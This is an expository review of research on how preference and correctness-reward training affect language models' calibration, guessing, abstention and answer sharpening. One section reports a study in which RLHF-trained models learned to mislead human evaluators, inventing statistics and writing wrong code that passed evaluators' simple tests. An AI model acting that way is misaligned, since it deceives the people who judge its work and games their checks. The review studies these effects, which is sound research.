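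This counterexample from Zhu and colleagues shows that supervised fine-tuning can cause a loss of calibration that readers of a before-and-after comparison would blame on preference feedback. It is weaker evidence that PPO is harmless, because they ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, LoRA also reduced the harm from supervised fine-tuning, so PPO on all the weights might have had a larger effect.

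### Why stated confidence can still be the better measure

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained on human preferences, on three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). This is unexpected if preference training teaches models to sound sure, because their stated confidence should then be a poor guide to whether they are right.

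Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token-probability confidence, which training may have badly damaged. They compared the two measures on the same trained models, rather than one measure before and after training, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that training harms calibration. Suppose training raises the ECE of token-probability confidence from 0.05 to 0.30 and that of stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.15. Both have become worse, but stated confidence now has half the error of token-probability confidence.

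The two effects make such a pattern plausible. Every preference pair affects the probabilities of answers, but the bonus for high confidence scores acts directly only when training answers contain such scores, and preference data generally have none. The Llama results fit this account, since ordinary PPO hardly changed stated confidence, while PPO with prompts that asked for confidence raised it almost to the maximum. They also suggest that a developer could destroy the advantage Tian and colleagues found by teaching a model to report its confidence and then training those reports with an ordinary reward model.

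### Wrong answers that convince people

A model can also persuade readers without stating any confidence, for example by giving better-looking arguments for the same wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong outputs more convincing. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

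Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

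The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

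| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. On the questions, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. They did not get careless with the trained models' outputs, since they still used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

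The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. Removing words like "certainly" would not have prevented any of these problems.

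The time limit probably matters a lot. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so the evaluators could not read the whole passage and had to rely on the model's argument. People with more time might be harder to mislead. But many of the people whose votes train reward models are also in a hurry, and if the outputs they judge already mislead them, the next round of preference data will contain more of their mistakes.

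Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with the true correctness of the output as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. The algorithm was the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. But replacing the judge with an automatic check is not enough. The reward in the programming experiment was already an automatic check, and it tested so little that the model could learn to pass it, and to convince people, without writing correct programs.

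## Why correctness rewards encourage guessing and ignore stated confidence

A perfect checker would have stopped wrong programs from earning the reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but two other problems would have remained. A reward for correctness gives nothing for "I don't know", so it encourages the model to guess. The reward is also the same whatever confidence the model states after its answer, so it does nothing to keep that confidence in line with the model's accuracy. The two problems call for different evidence because the reward encourages guessing but only fails to correct poorly calibrated confidence.

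### A guess costs nothing

When a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

They mainly criticise benchmarks rather than training rewards. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 with no false answers if it says "I don't know" to the other 30, and on average scores 73 with 27 false answers if it guesses. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour the one that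 guesses, even if no training reward encouraged guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a guess with a 10% chance of success loses 8 points on average. The ordinary correctness reward is the case t = 0, where any guess is worth making.

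GRPO training illustrates this incentive. Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times, with one lucky guess, five wrong guesses and two replies of "I don't know". The average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.125, so the lucky guess is 0.875 above it and the other seven responses are 0.125 below it. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If the model could tell the lucky guess from the others, it could learn to give only that answer. Otherwise, it can still learn to guess more often, and most of the extra guesses will be wrong. A group in which every response fails provides no training signal, so the pressure to guess comes from questions the model sometimes gets right.

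### Why the expected gradient on stated confidence is zero

Suppose the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then a confidence such as "90%". The checker scores only the answer, which the model has already written when it states its confidence. The advantage (the reward relative to the baseline) is therefore the same whatever confidence the model states.

This does not mean that training leaves the confidence tokens alone. As Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, standard GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If the answer is right, training also raises the probability of whatever confidence followed it. But these pushes cancel on average. Let h stand for the question, reasoning and answer, π(c | h) for the probability that the model then states confidence c, and A for the advantage. The expected gradient on the confidence tokens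 is

Σ π(c | h) × A × ∇log π(c | h) = A × Σ ∇π(c | h) = A × ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all confidence values. The first step works because A is the same for every c, and because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The second works because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change.

Suppose a model outputs "90%" with probability 0.8 and "50%" with probability 0.2, and its answer has an advantage of 0.75 either way. When it outputs "90%", the update raises the raw score for "90%" in proportion to 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.15. When it outputs "50%", the update lowers that same score in proportion to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The rise happens four times as often as the fall, so the two cancel on average, with 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.

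Wang and colleagues give a formula that also covers rewards that do depend on confidence. The average push on the score behind value i is

π_i × (u_i − J)

where π_i is the probability of stating that value, u_i is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. Under a correctness reward every u_i equals J, and the push is zero. A reward model that pays a bonus b for high confidence behaves differently. If the model states high confidence 80% of the time, the push towards high confidence is 0.8 × 0.2 × b = 0.16b. Such a bonus can account for the near-maximum confidence in Leng and colleagues' Llama model.

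A correctness reward doesn't push stated confidence up or down, so a model that starts out overconfident, as many do, can stay that way. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B to each of a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high even on wrong answers. Fan and colleagues found that a base model's stated confidence was also bunched around a few values, and training the model with GRPO did not spread them out.

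The derivation depends on whether the model states its confidence before or after its answer. Stating confidence first, or voicing doubts while reasoning, can change the answer and therefore the reward.

### How stated confidence can still shift

The expected gradient is zero only on average. Each training step uses a limited number of samples, so their effects rarely cancel exactly, and chance can make one confidence value more common. Once the other values are rare, the model seldom states them, so few updates can make them more common again.

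Clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update, can also upset the balance by removing some of the pushes that would have cancelled others. When the algorithm makes several updates from the same responses, it stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a confidence value with a probability of 5% can rise only to about 6%, while a value with a probability of 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%.

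Shared parameters probably matter more. The same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the stated confidence, so training a model to commit to an answer may also change the confidence it states. Training also changes the text that comes before the confidence, and more assured reasoning may lead the model to state a higher number even if training doesn't act directly on the confidence tokens. None of these effects has to raise confidence, so only experiments can show which way it moves.

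### Calibration before and after ordinary training

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for correctness alone, as a baseline for their own method, which also rewards calibrated confidence. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, once with mathematics problems and once with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so the model often had to guess, and a correct guess earned the full reward.

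The training prompt did not ask for confidence. At test time, the researchers added a sentence after each answer asking for it as a number from 0 to 100. Since the model had never stated its confidence during training, any change had to come through the shared parameters. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B, and Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table shows results before and after training, and its last column again estimates average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy.

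| Model and training data | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| | Six other datasets | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 95% → 99% |
| | Five other datasets | 48% → 53% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 93% → about 100% |
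| OLMo 2 7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16% → 62% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 95% → 100% |
| | Six other datasets | 48% → 51% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61% → 63% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 95% → 99% |
| | Six other datasets | 63% → 66% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 91% → 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | Mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 94% → 96% |
| | Eight other datasets | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 92% → 95% |

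On the kind of task used for training, ECE fell in four of five cases because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already very high. On other tasks, accuracy changed little and ECE rose in four of five cases, by 0.01 to 0.06. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article about the work, co-lead author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. That is true of most results on the other tasks, though the harm is small, but not of the results on the kind of task used for training.

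Estimated confidence rose in every row, but part of this rise may come from how Damani and colleagues asked the models for their confidence. They told the base model to analyse its confidence and report it as part of its response, while the trained model had to give a number straight after its answer. When they told the HotpotQA-trained Qwen2.5-7B to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, almost the same as the base model's 0.40. For that model, the apparent harm on unfamiliar tasks may therefore come mostly from the prompt.

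The AUROC results are no clearer. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones before training (AUROC between 0.53 and 0.56), so there was little discrimination for training to remove. Afterwards it did no better than chance (between 0.47 and 0.52). Yet the token-probability confidence of the HotpotQA-trained model had an AUROC of 0.72 on that dataset, so the model's probabilities contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC of stated confidence changed little, from 0.72 to 0.73 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.64 elsewhere.

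The averages reported by Damani and colleagues do not support their warning that correctness rewards often make models give more wrong answers in other domains. The share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B failed on unfamiliar tasks fell from 47% to 46% after HotpotQA training and from 52% to 48% after mathematics training. Wang and colleagues found a small rise, from 55% to 56%. But accuracy counts "I don't know" as a failure, so it cannot show whether a model has replaced honest abstentions with wrong answers. Questions with no right answer test this better.

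### Refusing unanswerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two contained mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and the third contained factual questions such as where all the aliens are. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

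Refusals fell in all four models. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, the refusal rate after training was below 10% in eleven of twelve cases. Even before training, the models answered most of the questions they should have refused.

During this training, refusing could never earn a reward, because every problem had an answer. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. With the same algorithm, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable problems on the same test instead of 8%. This is strong evidence that the earlier fall came from the incentives in the training data and not from PPO. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose only from 0% to 4%, and it needed a larger share of unanswerable problems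 to learn to refuse them.

The models may have reached high refusal rates without learning to recognise what they don't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions after training on the mixture, but the tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every question outside mathematics would have scored just as well. Qwen's accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, which may mean that it had begun to refuse some problems it could solve. The scoring also required the exact words "I don't know", so a response that pointed out the missing information but then gave an answer counted as a failure to refuse.

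### Less abstention but better stated confidence

A much larger test appears to show the same harm in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, because they lack context, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The paper compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on mathematics and science questions.

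This result doesn't isolate the effect of a correctness reward, because both reasoning models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on traces written by another model. The reward may have had an indirect effect on the Llama model, since DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its traces, was trained with reinforcement learning. But imitating traces that nearly always end in a definite answer could reduce abstention even without a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues' Tülu 3 results are more direct evidence about the reward, because abstention fell during the RLVR stage itself.

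The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces and then gave a definite final answer. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The same change had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the models were able to abstain in at least some of the cases where they had failed to.

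However, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Greater accuracy does not fully explain this improvement. On the factual questions in NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

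Both studies tested models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The Llama version abstained less than its ordinary counterpart, while the Qwen version stated its confidence more accurately than its counterpart. Since both learned from R1's traces, the opposite results probably reflect a difference in what the researchers measured. Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether models abstained unprompted. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level on every question and told the models to reason about it first, adding text to force this step when some skipped it. A model can answer a vague question without objecting and still report 60% confidence when asked.

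Yoon and colleagues attributed the better calibration to the reasoning, especially to considering alternatives and backtracking. They took the distilled Qwen model's reasoning on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, and cut everything that did not lead directly to its final answer. Accuracy stayed at 73%, but ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Removing only the passage about confidence raised ECE only to 0.06. Ordinary models also improved when their prompt included three examples of this slower reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03 without further training.

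These gains are compatible with a zero expected gradient on the confidence tokens. The derivation holds the reasoning fixed, but training can change the reasoning and so give the model better grounds for the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model had little reasoning to draw on, since its responses on that dataset averaged only 92 tokens. Longer reasoning did not eliminate overconfidence. Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models got roughly half the questions right on NonambigQA, and their ECE there was still between 0.20 and 0.29.

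## How correctness rewards concentrate a model's answers

A correctness reward acts directly on the probabilities of a model's answers, but it does not consistently raise or lower a confidence stated after the answer. Training can therefore change the model's token-probability and sampling confidence even if its stated confidence stays the same. Typically, the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, which is called sharpening. Sharpening can earn more reward even when the model learns nothing new.

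### Why committing to one answer pays

Suppose a calibrated model answers a large set of questions with two possible answers each, always giving one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%. Because the model is calibrated, the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. If the model samples its answers, it picks the likelier one and is right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and picks the other and is right 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), for a total accuracy of 52%. Always giving the likelier answer would raise accuracy to 60% and the reward by 8 points, but it would also raise sampling confidence from 60% to 100%, which is 40 points above accuracy.

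If q is the model's probability of giving the answer that is correct 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which increases until q reaches 1. The pretraining penalty on the same questions, −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.6.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Average reward | Confidence minus accuracy | Pretraining penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0 points | 0.67 |
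| 80% | 0.56 | 20 points | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 30 points | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.598 | 39 points | 1.85 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 40 points | infinite |

The result resembles preference collapse, except that the model's own odds decide which answer wins, not the votes of raters.

A majority vote over many samples from the original model would also be right 60% of the time. Pure sharpening therefore raises single-sample accuracy to that of the vote without changing the vote's accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report both accuracies for Qwen3-4B-Base after 20 steps of GRPO on mathematics. On MATH-500, single-sample accuracy rose by 26 points and the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose by 10. Much of the single-sample gain was thus sharpening, but the model must also have improved in some other way, because sharpening alone would not have made the vote more accurate.

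Other studies also find that much of what training brings out was already in the model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines 26 problems that a model solved only sometimes before training and more often afterwards. On all 26, the model had already stated the decisive step in its wrong attempts before training, but failed to carry it through or made an error elsewhere.

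Sharpening may not explain all of the gain from reinforcement learning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reaches single-answer accuracy comparable to GRPO's without training, by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that this method does not consistently recover the gain on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It recovered 90.5% of the gain by using the trained model's top token at the roughly 4% of positions where that token differed from the base model's. Training therefore seems to have changed a few of the model's choices as well as strengthening existing ones. The effect may also depend on the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning sharpened the model when it followed supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, but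 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, it raised both single-sample accuracy and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts.

### What the reward favours on a trained question

The two-answer example assumes that the model cannot tell when its likelier answer is right. On a training question, the checker supplies that information. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, a wrong answer B 50% and another wrong answer C 20%. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with β = 0.5, these probabilities become 76%, 17% and 7%. The optimum lowers the probability of every wrong answer by the same factor, so B is still 2.5 times as likely as C. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks, this optimum approaches the reference model restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

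Individual training steps, if anything, lower the probability of common errors more than that of rare ones. In this example, Wang and colleagues' formula gives average pushes of +0.21 for the right answer, −0.15 for B and −0.06 for C. The probability of B, the more common error, falls faster, which spreads the remaining probability more evenly over the wrong answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that training sharpens the distribution over correct responses and flattens the one over incorrect responses. Sharpening among correct responses reduces variety and may leave the model with only one way to solve a problem, but it does not make the model overconfident.

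Confident errors therefore need another explanation, and one possibility is that the model never finds the right answer during training. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep concentrating the model's probability on fewer answers, so it may settle on a wrong answer before it has sampled the right one often enough to learn it. After Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved occasionally when given many attempts.

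A real model also departs from the ideal because it cannot set the probabilities for each question separately. If it cannot represent the optimum exactly, a small β makes the pass rate matter more than staying close to the reference model. In a toy example by Dymetman, one distribution passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With a small β, it scores better on the objective than a distribution that passes 93% of the time and spreads its probability over the right answers almost exactly as the ideal solution does.

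### A habit of committing

Because a model uses the same weights for every question, it may also learn a general habit of committing to its most likely answer. This habit earns reward during training if that answer is usually right, but it would produce confident errors on new questions where the answer is wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a simpler version of this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. A model's outputs vary smoothly with its input, so extreme probabilities on a trained question carry over to similar questions, even though changing a single number in a problem can change the correct answer. Their proof's conclusion that every optimal model puts all its probability on one response is too strong, because Dymetman shows that any distribution over right answers earns the maximum reward.

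Measurements of training updates support the idea that a model's behaviour on one question comes mostly from training on the others. Wilson and colleagues estimated that, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution to the update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They also replaced the checker with a reward for giving the most common answer in the group, whether or not it was right. For five models at the start of training, the expected update under this reward pointed in the same direction as the update under true labels, within measurement error, so rewarding the most common answer at that stage has nearly the same effect as rewarding the correct one.

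This is the most direct evidence for a tendency to commit to the most likely answer, but the shared direction must contain more than that. Training on the votes also corrected the model's majority answer on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong. Committing to the most likely answer could not have fixed those, because that answer was wrong.

True labels also seem to limit this tendency. In the two-answer example, the gap between the average share of samples that agree with the majority and the average accuracy of a sample grows from 8 points to 40. In Wilson and colleagues' run with true labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points over 20 steps. With votes as the reward, it grew from 9 points to 15. Votes can widen the gap much further when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*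 (2026) describes a run on AIME problems where nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The most common answer's share of the samples approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that the majority's share grew much faster under votes than under true labels on another set of AIME problems. A correctness reward probably produces a milder form of the tendency, but its strength on unfamiliar questions remains uncertain.

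### Entropy collapse and overconfidence

Researchers usually track sharpening through entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is the average of −ln p over the possible outcomes. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.67, a 99–1 split has 0.06, and complete certainty has zero. A steep fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They traced the collapse in entropy to tokens with a positive advantage, which are those in responses that scored above the baseline. When the model samples such a token, the update raises its probability and lowers that of the alternatives. Jin and colleagues argue that likely tokens receive most of these increases because they are sampled most. Updates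 on tokens with a negative advantage spread the probability out.

The distribution sharpens systematically only if likely tokens also receive higher rewards on average. Sampling them more often is not enough because, as with stated confidence, the updates cancel on average when every token has the same advantage. The two-answer example meets this condition, since the more likely answer receives an average reward of 0.6 and the other receives 0.4.

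Jin and colleagues tested their account by training on only some tokens. The table gives the model's entropy per token and its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Tokens with positive or zero advantage only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Tokens with negative or zero advantage only | 0.884 | 42.7% |
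| GRPO with a bonus that holds entropy near its initial level | 0.309 | 45.4% |

The choice of tokens changed entropy about sixtyfold but barely changed accuracy. In this experiment, most of the gain in accuracy did not depend on a collapse in entropy, which counts against sharpening as the only source of improvement. However, entropy per token also reflects wording, so a model could phrase its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same answer every time.

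With the same checker, the degree of sharpening also varied widely with the algorithm's settings. GRPO with one update per batch ended with an entropy of 0.118, more than six times the entropy with four updates. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain more probability from each batch, prevented the collapse in entropy.

Jin and colleagues studied calibration by comparing the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher values. After GRPO, the values rose for both, and the gap between them narrowed. An entropy penalty strengthened both changes, while an entropy bonus weakened them. The larger of the two bonuses tested weakened them more.

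This is good evidence that the two go together, but part of the link follows from how the measure is defined. The average negative log-probability of sampled tokens is an estimate of entropy, so it has to fall when entropy collapses. The narrowing gap is more informative, though it may partly reflect both averages approaching their shared limit of zero. It does not show that the ranking of right responses above wrong ones got worse.

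Ma and colleagues report calibration error directly. During GRPO training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The effect is fairly small and was measured on one small set of difficult problems. The model was already badly overconfident before this training.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the model's entropy also fell on prompts outside mathematics, though less than on mathematics prompts. They also found that less varied training data produced lower entropy. Both results are consistent with a tendency to concentrate answers carrying over from the training task to other tasks.

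### An answer token that copies the reasoning

In a model that reasons before answering, much of the uncertainty may be gone by the time it writes the answer. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether prompts were safe. They measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, such as "B" or "Safe", given the reasoning before it.

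Before any further training, they sampled 64 responses to each question. In 95% to almost 100% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and hardly any of these expressed moderate confidence. Even those few would not have been favoured for their calibration by a correctness reward.

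To find out where the near-certainty came from, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind a decision with reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite decision. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. If the model had weighed the question again at this token, it should have become unsure or kept its original answer. They conclude that the model merely extracts the conclusion of the reasoning at this token. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the text points to an answer, and is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

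GRPO left this confidence almost unchanged. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 67% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.24, so its average confidence stayed at about 98%. ECE fell in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, mainly because accuracy rose. The reward neither caused nor corrected the overconfidence here. Earlier training may have caused it, since the starting models appear to be Qwen's released versions rather than purely pretrained ones.

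Supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning reduced the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.07. This fits the diagnosis, because there was no reasoning to copy, but the fine-tuning loss is a proper scoring rule and could have improved calibration by itself. Yaldiz and colleagues propose a remedy that acts directly on the decision token.

If each response shows no uncertainty about its own conclusion, the remaining uncertainty should appear as disagreement between responses. Reasoning seems to reduce some of this disagreement too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves their weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance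 rose from 38% to 51%. The pattern also held on the subset of problems that the model repeatedly got wrong in both modes.

Agreement between samples was still a useful guide to correctness. For the smaller model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On four other datasets, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. The probability of the answer tokens did worse. In a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness, its coefficient for the smaller model was positive without reasoning and negative with it. Because the signals are correlated, a negative coefficient does not prove that the probability is misleading by itself, but it is consistent with the idea that the probability measures commitment to a conclusion. Each model's weights were the same with and without reasoning, which is a reason not to attribute all the concentration in reasoning models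 to the correctness reward.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence through the whole response, not only at the decision token. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and the second learned through GRPO with a correctness reward. The third learned through on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model provides a target for every token.

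Li and colleagues measure confidence as the average of −ln p over the most likely candidates for the next token. The score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because p is then very small for the others. The score at the first position, before the reasoning starts, might indicate how hard the problem is, so they tested whether it ranked problems the model solved by majority vote above those it did not. For finished solutions, they averaged the score over all tokens, kept the most confident 10% of the attempts at each problem and took a vote among those.

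| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO with correctness reward | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After GRPO, the model's confidence before reasoning ranked problems worse than chance on all four test sets. On MATH-500, the largest, the AUROC was 0.255. The model tended to be more confident at the first token when it was about to fail, which is dangerous for a system that uses this score to decide which problems to pass to a stronger model. The score still contained information, because reversing the ranking would give an average AUROC of 0.680, higher than any in the table. But a developer would need checked answers to discover that the ranking was reversed, and the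 direction might change on other tasks.

On AIME 2024, right and wrong solutions had almost the same scores at the start, but their scores separated once the model had settled on a line of reasoning. Stopping low-confidence attempts early raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 21.6% to 25.1% while keeping half of the tokens. With only 30% of the tokens kept, accuracy was 22.9%.

Filtering finished solutions by the model's confidence improved on the ordinary vote by 5.4 points for the GRPO model, but hurt the two models that had learned from the larger one. More than half of the total gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and there was no gain on the AMC competition problems. Li and colleagues tested a single 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, their result shows that sharpening does not always destroy all information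 about correctness.

This result may differ from the narrowing gap that Jin and colleagues found after GRPO because the two studies started from different models and used different scores. The log-probability of a sampled token cannot rise above zero, so the scores of right and wrong responses bunch together as the model becomes more certain. Li and colleagues' score has no upper limit and keeps rising as the alternatives become less likely, so it can preserve differences that log-probability compresses. Their score can help a developer choose among several attempts, but it is not a probability, and turning it into a percentage that users can rely on would require fitting it to answers of known correctness.

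## Side-by-side tests of the two kinds of training

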